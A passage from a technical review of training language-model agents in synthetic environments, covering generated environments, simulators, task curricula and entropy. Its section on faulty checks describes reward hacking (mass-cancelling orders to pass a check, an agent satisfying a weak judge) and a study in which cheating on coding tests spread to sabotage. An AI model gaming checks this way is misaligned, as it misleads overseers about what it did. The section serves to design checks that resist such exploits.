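Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, start instead from existing collections of tasks and have a model infer what kind of environment each task belongs to. They generate the records before the task, so that no task involves cancelling an order that doesn't exist. They also test each environment before using it. One agent, which cannot see the code, sends 100 calls to the tools, some deliberately invalid, such as deleting a missing file. A second agent reads the code, the response and the change in the records, and judges whether the tool worked correctly. Song and colleagues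 discarded environments that scored below 85% and ended up with 191. Each environment cost about $1, three-quarters of it for testing. They also made roughly 7,000 scenarios, each with starting records, a task and its checks, for about 6 cents apiece. At those rates the whole collection cost around $640.

The generated code has many bugs. Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 of their environments, and the models found at least one bug in 74% and 83% of the environments, respectively. Many bugs were minor, such as a tool that mishandles a missing value. More importantly, the models estimated that bugs made 14.0% and 11.5% of tasks impossible, compared with 57.1% and 46.8% for EnvScaler's environments. This comparison comes from a competitor, but the gap has a plausible explanation. EnvScaler's agents test one tool call at a time, and every tool can work even when a task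 requires a record or tool that doesn't exist.

Impossible tasks are also hard to tell from difficult ones. In Wang and colleagues' training runs, 24% to 28% of the tasks were never solved, depending on the model. These probably included both difficult tasks and impossible ones.

### Copies of real apps

If the target is a particular app, a developer can copy it. *WebHarbor* copied whole websites, while *GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) built one small app per task, copying services that run inside WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. An existing agent attempts the task on the real service, and the pipeline saves its screenshots and actions. Failed attempts are useful too, because they show what the pages look like and how they connect. A coding model then writes a web app containing only what the task needs, plus some wrong items to choose from. It also writes a function that calculates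 the reward from the app's internal data, and a script that clicks through the correct solution to confirm that the buttons work and the function gives the reward.

Only 27% of the apps passed their own tests on the first try, and 83% passed within five. Cao and colleagues also trained on the 17% that still failed, to keep the same task set as their real-app comparison. All 1,118 apps cost $302. An action takes 0.42 seconds on a copy and 4.81 seconds on the real service. Cao and colleagues estimate that one pass through 1,000 tasks, with 12 attempts at each, would cost more than $28,000 on rented phones.

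They tested the trained agents on 149 other tasks in the real services, with people judging success. The starting model completed 55, a model trained on the real services completed 61, and one trained only on the copies completed 63. The difference between the two trained models could easily be chance. Training on the copies worked about as well as training on the real services and cost almost nothing, although neither helped much.

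### A language model in place of the program

A developer can also have a language model write the environment's responses instead of coding the environment. DreamGym, for example, trains agents this way. The method can cover anything the model can describe, but the descriptions have to be accurate.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models exactly predict an environment's next response, given the true history and the agent's latest action. They tested five text environments. In ALFWorld, a household environment, GPT-4o was right 44% of the time without examples, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 77% of the time after seeing three. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on recorded rollouts reached 99.9% in ALFWorld, but only 79% in WebShop, where each response depends on a large product catalogue.

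If errors at these rates were independent, a 20-step rollout would be error-free 97% of the time in ALFWorld and 1% of the time in WebShop. Many of the WebShop errors are harmless, however. Li, Wang and colleagues also had agents complete tasks inside the model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' success rate when acting directly in the real environment. This ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. With GPT-4o as the agent, the WebShop ratio was 0.56, but it rose to nearly 1 when each rollout began with real search results, so a small amount of real data can prevent much of the drop in success.

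The simulated environment tends to be less reliable for weaker agents. For GPT-4o-mini in WebShop the ratio was 0.16, though it rests on very few successes. The simulating models were trained on GPT-4o's rollouts, which seldom include the odd actions a weaker agent takes. This is a problem for reinforcement learning because a policy often takes odd actions early in the synthetic stage. Recording several agents helps. In SciWorld, an environment of simple science experiments, GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 when the training data came from four agents rather than one.

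The simulation requires many recordings. Li, Wang and colleagues collected 40,000 rollouts for each of the simpler environments, although about 20,000 would have been enough, and 70,000 for WebShop. A developer who can collect that many rollouts from the real system may not need a substitute. Running the simulation also takes a model call for every step. Wang and colleagues' training uses 1,024 rollouts per update with up to 20 turns each, so it would need as many as 20,480 calls per update.

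They compared the two approaches by training agents on the same tasks and tools, with either code or GPT-5 producing the responses. They then tested the agents on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which measures how well a model calls software tools. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.83 before training, 65.94 after training with code, and 52.53 after training with GPT-5. At 14 billion parameters the gap was much smaller, 70.18 with code against 67.68 with GPT-5. GPT-5 was not fine-tuned for the role, so a specialised simulator might do better. Code is the safer choice wherever someone can write down the rules, and a language model can fill in the rest. Song and colleagues combine the two in some of their scenarios, where code keeps the records and a model plays the customer.

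### How many environments, and how varied

In an early study of how many training tasks agents need, Cobbe and colleagues (2020) trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 Procgen levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on few levels memorised them, and in some games it took about 10,000 levels to close the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar levels.

Language-model agents show a similar pattern with whole environments. Wang and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model on 10, 100 or 526 of their environments. With 10, the agent became much worse, probably because it had overfitted to them. With 100 it improved substantially, and with 526 it improved further. Cao and colleagues trained on 240, 480 and 969 apps, and success rose with each increase. However, they measured success on synthetic copies of the test tasks, so the result doesn't show whether more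 synthetic apps also help on the real services.

A simulated score can hide the problem. As and colleagues trained a walking policy for a four-legged robot with either 128 or 8,192 randomised simulators, and the two policies did about equally well in simulation. On the real robot, the policy trained with 128 simulators was less stable and earned much less reward. Changing the number of simulators also changes the mix of data in each update, so variety may not fully explain the difference.

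Xu and colleagues argue that making a problem harder doesn't make it different, because a longer list, for example, still requires the same method and invites the same mistakes. They trained two small models on 8, 64, 512 or all 2,739 of their problem generators, with each smaller set contained in the next, and tested them on five benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. Both models did better with every increase in the number of generators. With 8 generators, the model kept advancing to harder problems within each one, but this did not make up for having fewer kinds of problem.

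With a fixed training budget, adding generators means less practice on each and less progress towards its harder levels. Having more problems doesn't guarantee better results either. In the same experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on a fixed collection of 103,000 mathematics problems averaged 51.08 across the five benchmarks, slightly below the 52.04 it reached with a collection of about 7,500. Training on the generators, with difficulty adjusted to the model's success rate, gave 54.25. A smaller set of human-written generators came close, at 53.52, so the scaling curve is stronger evidence for mass-producing generators than this comparison is.

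How closely synthetic environments resemble the test may matter less than expected. Song and colleagues ranked their environments by similarity to those in a BFCL test, then trained on either the most similar or the least similar half. Both halves gave similar scores, well above the starting model's. In a second experiment, most of the benefit came from the first 20 environments, with slower gains after that. Both experiments trained the model to imitate a stronger one's rollouts, so the results might differ with reinforcement learning.

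### One deep environment

Training on broad collections of tasks helps less on long tasks than on short ones. Training on hundreds of small services taught Wang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model to use tools properly. When they divided the BFCL tasks by the number of tool calls required, training had raised the model's score by 26.7 points on simple tasks, 15.3 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, the corresponding gains were 9.3, 6.2 and 4.5 points.

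*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and simulates one environment in detail, the support desk of an online shop for computer parts, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of 14 kinds. Experts wrote the tasks and a list of criteria for each. The data include conflicting timestamps, incomplete records and searches that cut off their results without warning. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product. The search returned its maximum of ten, reaching back only to 18 November, and the model reported those ten as the complete list. A generator that writes a clean database to fit a list of tasks is unlikely to include this problem, and Song and colleagues list the lack of delays, network faults and error patterns among the limits of their own environments.

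Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, for one pass over 1,000 tasks, rewarding it for the share of criteria it met. The share of 150 held-out tasks on which it met every criterion rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Its scores also rose on tests outside the shop, from 68.7% to 76.1% on the retail part of τ²-bench and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks across 32 applications. The share of Toolathlon tasks it solved in all three attempts rose from 9.3% to 17.6%.

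This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, whose agent got worse with ten environments. The number of tasks may explain the difference. Their training set had about six tasks per environment, so ten environments would have supplied only about 60, while the computer shop supplied 1,000. The models also differed enormously in size. The two results are compatible if a policy needs many different tasks and it matters less whether they come from one detailed environment or hundreds of simple ones.

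There is less evidence that realism itself helps. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, the company that makes the environment, and they left a comparison with a simplified version of the shop to future work. Their experiment shows that training in one detailed environment can transfer widely, but not that the detail caused the transfer.

### Faulty checks

Reward hacking is when a policy earns its reward by satisfying the check without doing the task. Suppose the task is to cancel one customer's order, and the check tests only whether that order is cancelled. Cancelling every order in the shop also passes, and the agent doesn't have to find the right one. Say the policy does this in 2% of its attempts, while an honest attempt works 30% of the time. The average reward is then 0.314, so cancelling everything has an advantage of about +0.69, while an honest attempt averages about −0.01. With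 16 attempts per task, 28% of groups include at least one mass cancellation, and the updates will make it steadily more common.

It is easy to make this kind of mistake when giving partial credit. Cao and colleagues use the example of ordering a beef burger without onions. Their reward function gives half a mark if the cart contains a burger and half if it contains no onions. An empty cart contains no onions, so doing nothing earns 0.5, and an agent that orders a burger with onions gets no more than that for its progress. Giving the onion mark only when there is a burger in the cart would fix this. Song and colleagues reward an agent for the share of conditions that hold at the end of a rollout, which has the same weakness whenever a condition already holds at the start. Running every check on the untouched starting state exposes all such cases, because the score there should be zero.

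Checks can also reject good work. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent succeeded in creating a routine, but the database looked the same before and after, so a program looking for a change would have recorded a failure. In another, an error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to that one instead of the original. Every tool call reported success, so a model reading only the transcript might have passed it, but the database showed that the intended event hadn't changed. Wang and colleagues therefore give GPT-5 both the transcript and the program's findings, and let it decide. They trained agents with each kind of check and compared them on BFCL and τ²-bench:

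| Model size | Check used in training | BFCL | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None (before training) | 54.92 | 15.83 |
| 4B | Language model only | 51.92 | 15.65 |
| 4B | Program only | 55.66 | 14.93 |
| 4B | Both | 64.50 | 22.57 |
| 8B | None (before training) | 53.83 | 26.44 |
| 8B | Language model only | 55.46 | 26.44 |
| 8B | Program only | 60.00 | 29.59 |
| 8B | Both | 65.94 | 33.45 |
| 14B | None (before training) | 61.25 | 36.69 |
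| 14B | Language model only | 65.44 | 31.03 |
| 14B | Program only | 65.04 | 29.50 |
| 14B | Both | 70.18 | 39.03 |

The environments and tasks were the same throughout, but the smallest model gained almost nothing from training with either check alone. The largest model did worse on τ²-bench than before training. The combined check cost about $1.80 per training step.

Most validation tests whether a check accepts correct work. Cao and colleagues do this with click-through scripts, and Xu and colleagues do it by running independent solutions. Wang and colleagues also tested consistency, by having three models judge 100 rollouts five times each. GPT-5.1 gave at least one dissenting verdict on 9.2% of the rollouts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 18.0% and Qwen3.5 on 23.7%. A consistent judge can still be wrong, so its verdicts also need to be compared with a more reliable standard. When Cao and colleagues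 graded their best agent on copies of the test tasks, a model judging from screenshots passed it on 71.8% of them, while the reward functions passed it on 49.0%. In one case the screenshot judge missed that the agent had chosen the wrong stops for a taxi ride.

A lenient judge doesn't always harm training. An agent trained on the copies with the screenshot judge completed 62 of the 149 real tasks, one fewer than the agent trained with reward functions. But Yang and colleagues' web agent learned to satisfy a weak judge instead of doing its tasks, so a developer can't assume that a lenient judge will be harmless.

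To test whether a check rejects bad work, the developer can write attempts that should fail, such as changing the wrong record, changing every record, or claiming success without doing anything, and confirm that they score zero. Reading a sample of the highest-scoring rollouts during training also helps, especially after a sudden jump in reward.

A policy can carry what it learns from a flawed reward over to other tasks. Wang and colleagues penalised badly formed tool calls, but their rules also penalised refusing to use a tool. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 76.42 to 70.80 on the part of BFCL that tests whether a model invents a tool call when it shouldn't make one. Wang and colleagues think the penalty probably caused the drop. Scores for the other two model sizes hardly changed.

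A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can also misbehave elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, researchers at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tests and then trained it in real coding environments where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious requests in situations unrelated to the tests. When the instructions during training described the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. The study shows what learning an exploit can lead to, but because the researchers taught the model how to cheat, it gives little evidence of how often ordinary bugs lead models to learn one.

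In generated environments, the first flaws to look for are the ones they share. A single prompt may produce the checks for a thousand environments, and if it doesn't require checking whether anything else in the database changed, all of them can have the same loophole.

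## Ordering the tasks and ending the synthetic stage

A developer with thousands of working synthetic tasks has to decide which ones the policy trains on at each point and when to move on to the real ones. Most research has studied the order, although a random mixture is hard to beat. Far fewer experiments have tested when to switch.

### Measuring difficulty

The difficulty of a task depends on the policy, so it is usually measured by the pass rate, $p$, the share of attempts at the task on which the current policy succeeds. Generated tasks often have a setting related to difficulty, such as the number of blocks to stack, but it stays the same as the policy improves, and a task the policy fails early in training may be trivial later.

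A pass rate estimated from a few attempts is noisy. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points with eight attempts and about 9 with 32. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, a study from Meta, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried eight attempts per task, found the estimates too noisy, and settled on 32. Most schedules reduce the noise by sorting tasks into a few categories and averaging within each.

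A task's pass rate also depends on which model attempts it. Sancaktar and colleagues measured difficulty with gpt-oss-120b and then trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, so a task of medium difficulty for the large model was probably hard for the small ones. The difficulty labels stayed the same while the small models improved.

### Why middling tasks teach most

Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. The average reward is then $p$, and the variance of the reward is

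$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is zero when the policy always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at 0.25 when $p = 0.5$. *LearnAlign* (2025) interprets $p$ as how often the policy produces a success to learn from and $1-p$ as how much room it has left to improve, so a useful task needs both.

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) formalized this in *LILO*, proving that the improvement from one policy-gradient update is at most $p(1-p)$ times another factor, provided that certain terms in the gradient are uncorrelated. *MMR1* (2025) adds a lower bound, also proportional to the variance, under its own assumptions.

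The effect is stronger in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most experiments in this area use. GRPO scores each attempt against others at the same task and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the policy succeeds 2% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail with probability $0.98^8$, or 85%. When they all fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task.

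| Pass rate | Reward variance | Chance that eight attempts all have the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 85% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 25% | 0.19 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 98% | 0.02 | 85% |

In the other 15% of cases at a pass rate of 2%, there is usually one success. Its advantage is +2.65, and each failure gets −0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success a large weight, and Foster and colleagues point out that this division removes the link between $p$ and the expected size of the update. A group can still have no signal. More attempts reduce this risk, but 64 attempts at this task would all fail 27% of the time.

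Foster and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics questions. At each step they drew at least four times as many questions as they needed, had the model try each one eight times, and trained on those with the highest $p(1-p)$. In five comparisons, this raised final test accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 points and reached the ordinary method's best score in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps.

A task can have high variance without being learnable. Foster and colleagues give the example of guessing a coin flip, where the pass rate stays at 50% however long the policy trains. A synthetic task whose check passes or fails at random behaves the same way. A schedule that favours tasks with middling pass rates will therefore favour some broken ones too, so a task that stays near 50% for a long time is worth inspecting.

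### Fixed stages and gradual schedules

The oldest schedule trains on the easiest tasks for a fixed number of steps, then on the next level, and so on. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (Parashar, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compares this schedule with a random mixture and with two new gradual schedules, called E2H. It divides each set of tasks into four levels: trivial, easy, medium and hard.

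The first experiments tested whether the easy levels help at all. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved no hard puzzles after training only on hard ones, or on a mixture of hard, medium and easy ones. When the mixture also included trivial puzzles, the model solved 21.1% of the hard ones, as expected from the exploration argument. Trivial tasks did not help in Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. It scored 21.2% on hard problems without them and 18.1% with them.

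The cosine version of E2H changes the proportions of tasks at each difficulty level smoothly. At the start, half the tasks are trivial, a third are easy, a sixth are medium and none are hard. Halfway through, the four levels have equal shares, and by the end the starting proportions have reversed.

The Gaussian version has two settings. It places the levels at positions $k = 0, 1, 2, 3$ on a line and moves a point $x_t$ along it, so that at step $t$ of $T$ each level's share is proportional to

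$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_t - k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad x_t = 3\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\beta}.$$

A small $\sigma$ concentrates training on the level nearest the target difficulty, and a small $\beta$ moves the target quickly past the easy levels. With both at 0.5, training begins with 88% trivial and 12% easy tasks. A quarter of the way through, easy and medium tasks each make up 49%, and at the end 88% of tasks are hard.

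The table gives the percentage of hard problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved after training on each schedule. MATH is a collection of competition mathematics problems.

| Schedule | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixture | 26.3 | 18.1 | 46.3 |
| Fixed stages | 5.8 | 31.5 | 46.7 |
| Cosine | 0.0 | 15.8 | 47.6 |
| Gaussian, $\beta=0.25$, $\sigma=0.75$ | 32.9 | 18.9 | 47.9 |
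| Gaussian, $\beta=0.5$, $\sigma=0.5$ | 10.5 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| Gaussian, $\beta=0.75$, $\sigma=0.25$ | 2.0 | 17.1 | 46.7 |

The Gaussian schedule can do much better than the mixture, but only with the right settings. In their main comparison, Parashar and colleagues use the best of the three settings for each benchmark. A developer who had chosen 0.5 for both settings would have more than doubled the mixture's score on Countdown but scored well under half the mixture's score on Blocksworld. Another comparison in the paper lists the mixture's Blocksworld score as 21.1, so a gap of five or six points may mean little.

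Parashar and colleagues attribute the failures to spending too long on easy tasks, where the model settles into short answers that don't work on harder ones. This fits the Blocksworld results, where the best setting moved past the easy levels fastest. The problem was even clearer in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which solved every trivial Blocksworld puzzle and none of the others after training in fixed stages. With the random mixture, it solved 38.9% of the hard ones.

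### Easy first in agent environments

Xi and colleagues ran a simpler comparison in their five text environments. They split the tasks into an easy half and a hard half by the untrained 7B model's average score, then trained models on one half, on both halves mixed, or on one half and then the other. The table gives overall scores on the test tasks.

| Model and environment | Easy only | Hard only | Mixture | Easy, then hard | Hard, then easy |
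|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B WebShop | 81.6 | 85.2 | 87.9 | 88.7 | 85.7 |
| 3B SearchQA | 36.6 | 35.3 | 41.8 | 38.5 | 37.7 |
| 3B TextCraft | 76.9 | 72.3 | 73.9 | 76.3 | 73.0 |
| 3B ALFWorld | 85.1 | 93.8 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 93.6 |
| 3B BabyAI | 87.3 | 86.0 | 86.6 | 89.3 | 88.6 |
| 7B WebShop | 82.0 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| 7B SearchQA | 40.5 | 46.9 | 46.1 | 44.8 | 42.3 |
| 7B TextCraft | 76.4 | 81.3 | 80.9 | 83.8 | 81.4 |
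| 7B ALFWorld | 91.2 | 95.4 | 92.0 | 93.6 | 91.1 |
| 7B BabyAI | 87.2 | 86.5 | 88.8 | 90.2 | 86.5 |

Xi and colleagues write that easy-then-hard training gives the best results "in most cases", but it was the best of the five options in only 5 of 10 cases. It beat the mixture in 7, and its average lead over the mixture across all ten was 0.6 points, a difference small enough that it could come from randomness in training. The order of the two halves had a more consistent effect. Easy-then-hard beat hard-then-easy in 9 of 10 cases, by about 2 points on average.

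One of the mixture results can't be right. For the 7B model on ALFWorld, the paper reports 97.7 on easy tasks, 97.2 on hard tasks and 92.0 overall, but an average can't be lower than both of its parts. The 92.0 also appears in Xi and colleagues' comparison across environments, so the mistake is probably in the score for hard tasks. If that score were correct, the overall figure would be about 97, and easy-then-hard would beat the mixture in only 6 cases. The 7B model's mixture scores on TextCraft and BabyAI are also slightly inconsistent, but correcting them wouldn't change the count.

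The easy half may have helped so little because the hard half wasn't very hard. The untrained 7B model already scored between 10% and 48% on it, so many groups of eight attempts would have contained both better and worse results. In Blocksworld, where the untrained model solved none of the hard puzzles, the easier ones were decisive.

### Adapting to the policy's results

A fixed schedule can be too fast for one model and too slow for another, so adaptive methods use the policy's recent results to choose the next tasks. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treats this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler learns which slot machine pays best by playing them. Each category of tasks corresponds to a machine, and how much the policy seems to learn from it corresponds to the payout.

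1. Sort the tasks into categories by difficulty or type, and give each category a score of zero.
2. Pick categories at random for each batch, giving those with higher scores a better chance, and draw tasks from them.
3. Train the policy on the batch.
4. For each category in the batch, calculate the average size of the advantages, ignoring their signs. Move the category's score part of the way towards this number, then return to step 2.

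In GRPO, on a task with pass rate $p$, a success has an advantage of $(1-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and a failure has $-p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The average absolute advantage is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.6 at 10% or 90%. The method therefore moves training towards tasks that the policy solves about half the time, and these get harder as the policy improves.

Chen and colleagues tested models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on three kinds of puzzle and on mathematics, making 18 comparisons. Training strictly from easy to hard beat a random mixture in 7 of them, and the adaptive method beat it in 14. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest, where the 3B model's accuracy rose from 7.5% to 10%. That is about six more correct answers out of 240, since the model answered each of the 30 questions eight times. The figures come from each run's best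 checkpoint, which inflates the results for every method.

An outside test by Parashar and colleagues, on their own benchmarks, was less favourable to the adaptive method. On hard problems it beat the mixture in all four comparisons on mathematics questions and lost all four on Blocksworld and Countdown. They were promoting a rival method and say that the adaptive method needs careful tuning for each model and dataset, which may explain some of the difference.

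The adaptive method also has the coin-flip problem, because it rewards a category for having a middling pass rate, whether or not the policy is improving. An older teacher–student method by Matiisen and colleagues, which *Ladders of Thought* (2026) adapts, rewards a category when accuracy on it rises above its recent average. Under this rule, a category whose checks pass at random would earn no reward on average, but the developer has to measure accuracy repeatedly during training.

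### When the useful tasks run out

A schedule that only reorders a fixed set of tasks can run out of useful ones, because the policy masters the easy tasks and never solves the hardest. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) compared methods that select from fixed difficulty levels with one that keeps creating new levels. In one test, the model had to calculate exact probabilities for rolls of several dice. With fixed levels, random selection reached 31.9% and Chen and colleagues' method reached 33.3%, and progress stopped after 100 to 200 steps. The method that created new levels reached 71.8% at 500 steps and was still improving.

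The method scores each task by the share of attempts that failed, or zero if they all failed. With eight attempts, the average score is highest for tasks with a pass rate of about 26%, so the method favours somewhat harder tasks than Chen and colleagues' method. The program then takes high-scoring levels and changes one setting at a time, for example by adding a die. This step accounts for most of the gain. Changing existing levels without adding random ones gave 62.5%, while adding random new levels instead gave 33.5%.

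The dice result is the largest in the paper. In shorter, 200-step runs on other tasks, the method beat the best alternative by 3.7 to 6.2 points. It also needs a generator with adjustable settings, which many copied websites and apps don't have.

*Question Begets Question* (2026) describes a similar loop for mathematics problems without such settings. It starts with problems that the model solves 8 to 15 times out of 16 and creates variants of them. After each round of training, it drops the problems that the model now solves every time or fewer than eight times, and creates the next set from the rest.

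Adding more real tasks can also bring diminishing returns. Sancaktar and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 25,000 real programming-contest problems and then on 81,000. Performance levelled off early in both cases, and the larger set gave little extra benefit. With the same amount of training, the smaller set plus 20,000 synthetic problems produced better results than the 81,000 real problems on most measures of coding ability. They concluded that a lack of variety limited progress more than a lack of volume.

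### Stepping stones and reversed schedules

Sancaktar and colleagues also tested whether it helps to build easier versions of a hard problem. A large model wrote a medium and an easy version of each hard problem around the same idea, which produced 1,012 sets of three. In one set, the easy problem is to find the smallest angle between two compass bearings, the medium one is to find the smallest sector that covers a list of bearings, and the hard one is to find that sector at every point of a map. The comparison group had the same spread of difficulty, but its problems were unrelated.

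With the related sets, the model solved more of the medium and hard problems it trained on. Gains on outside benchmarks were marginal, and they were most consistent when training switched abruptly from one difficulty level to the next. The unrelated problems covered a wider range, which may have offset the benefit of working up through related ones.

In another experiment, each training run used 3,036 problems of a single difficulty. Easy problems gave fast early gains, but medium ones did as well or better overall, particularly on harder test problems. Hard problems led to much slower progress.

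Sancaktar and colleagues then compared whole schedules. Training from easy to hard gave fast progress but weaker results on harder test problems. A uniform mixture also did poorly, because the easy problems dominated. Starting with medium problems and moving to easier ones gave more balanced results, but scores on medium and hard test problems stopped improving, and sometimes fell slightly, after the move. Starting with the hardest problems made results vary widely between runs. They say it is unclear whether any reversed schedule beats training on medium problems throughout.

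Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues trained a model on Countdown from hard to easy, and it did much worse than one trained on a random mixture. The results may differ because of the models' starting ability, since a model that already solves some medium problems can learn from them immediately. The code experiments support avoiding very easy and nearly impossible tasks but give little reason to adopt any particular order.

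The range of tasks made a clearer difference than the order. Sancaktar and colleagues trained one model on 20,000 problems of a single kind, writing a program that matches given examples. They trained another on 5,000 problems of each of four kinds: the same exercise, predicting a program's output, working out its input, and finding inputs that break it. The second model did better on mathematics, which neither had trained on. On coding, it was slightly less accurate on a single attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts.

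A sensible default is therefore to train on a varied random mixture of tasks, excluding those the policy always or never solves and replacing tasks as the policy masters them. If the policy solves almost none of the tasks, it should train on easier ones first, for as short a time as possible.

### Whether to train until progress stops

In the basic recipe, the synthetic stage continues until the success rate stops rising. This may be too long, because synthetic training also changes how well the policy can later learn from the real tasks.

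The best-studied change is a fall in entropy, which measures how varied the policy's actions are. For a given observation it is

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\,\log \pi(a \mid o).$$

If the policy finds two actions equally likely, the entropy is 0.69, and if it gives one of them a 99% chance, the entropy is 0.06. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy drops steeply early in training, and that performance stops improving as entropy runs out. The performance score $R$ followed a simple curve,

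$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and dataset. When entropy reaches zero, the score can go no higher than $b - a$.

Cui and colleagues found that, across 11 models, entropy fell by 73% in about the first twelfth of training, while the models made 76% of their eventual gains. They also fitted a curve to the first 36 steps and used it to predict performance over the next 200 to within about 1%. If the synthetic stage follows this pattern, most of its training time yields about a quarter of the improvement and removes much of the remaining variety in the model's outputs.

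Entropy falls because the model is usually right when it is confident. When a likely action succeeds, the update makes it more likely, which lowers entropy. Success from an unlikely action raises entropy, but this happens less often. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) confirms this imbalance at the level of single words. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer.) Updates that lower entropy outweigh those that raise it, until the two nearly balance and entropy levels off.

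Low entropy is a particular problem in the real stage. Even at a pass rate of 10%, more than half of all groups of eight attempts contain a success, provided that the attempts vary. If the attempts are nearly identical, they succeed or fail together, and GRPO learns nothing from them. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) makes the related point that low entropy limits the size of later updates.

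Cui and colleagues slowed the fall in entropy by limiting updates on the small share of words that reduce it most. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the method's guide in a training library's documentation, one version kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO did. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model.

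It is less certain that low entropy causes the lack of progress. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to conflicting findings and reports changes in entropy that a standard explanation doesn't predict. In one training run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), entropy stayed high but accuracy rose and fell without a trend, so high entropy alone doesn't ensure progress.

Long training might also leave a policy less able to learn new things, regardless of its entropy. The evidence is thin and mixed. Foster and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through heavy reinforcement learning and trained it further on questions with high $p(1-p)$ from the same dataset, but it barely improved. They suggest that the model may have been too small, may have overfitted, or may have forgotten old questions as it learned new ones. By contrast, Xi and colleagues took a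 7B model that had finished training on WebShop and trained it on TextCraft, where it scored 82.50, slightly above the 80.88 of a model trained on TextCraft alone.

A policy can also become too specialised in its simulator, as the 7B model did when training on BabyAI ruined its performance in the shop. The order of environments affects this. A model that Xi and colleagues trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.63 points higher on TextCraft, which it had never seen, than one trained in the opposite order. They see this as another case of easy-to-hard training, because BabyAI gives more detailed feedback. Alternatively, the most recent environment may leave the strongest habits. Either explanation supports ending the synthetic stage with the environment that most resembles the real one. But these results compare different environments, not different lengths of training in one, so they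 don't show when specialisation sets in.

### Signs that the stage should end

Developers can watch for several signs during training.

1. Most groups of attempts have identical results. At a pass rate of 95%, all eight attempts succeed 66% of the time. If harder or more varied tasks bring back mixed results, the stage can continue with those.
2. Success on the training tasks rises while success on new synthetic tasks doesn't. In one of Foster and colleagues' experiments, accuracy approached 95% on the training questions and stayed below 60% on the test questions.
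3. The policy's attempts at a task all use the same approach. The entropy of its word choices can miss this, because a policy can word one strategy in many ways. In an example from *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), the entropy of the strategies fell from 2.77 to 2.14 while that of the words rose from 6.85 to 7.27.
4. Success on a small sample of real tasks stops rising or begins to fall. The policy should attempt these tasks without training on them, and they should not be the held-out real tasks, since using those to choose a stopping point would spoil the final test.

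The last sign is the most direct, because it measures what the synthetic stage is meant to improve. It can still mislead if a policy does well on real tasks immediately but has little capacity left to learn from them. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy fell faster on prompts from the training domain than on others. A policy that has become repetitive in the simulator may therefore still vary its attempts on real tasks, so it is worth checking variety on both.

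None of these studies varied the length of the synthetic stage and then measured how well the policy did after fine-tuning on real tasks. The closest is Bengio and colleagues' experiment with shapes, in which the network did best after spending half its time on the easy set, but that was image classification. A developer can run the missing experiment on a small scale by saving the policy a quarter of the way through the synthetic stage, halfway through and at the end. Each copy then gets the same short period of training on real tasks, and the developer compares them on held-out real tasks. This adds only two short fine-tuning runs, since one synthetic run produces all three copies.

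## Fine-tuning on the few real tasks

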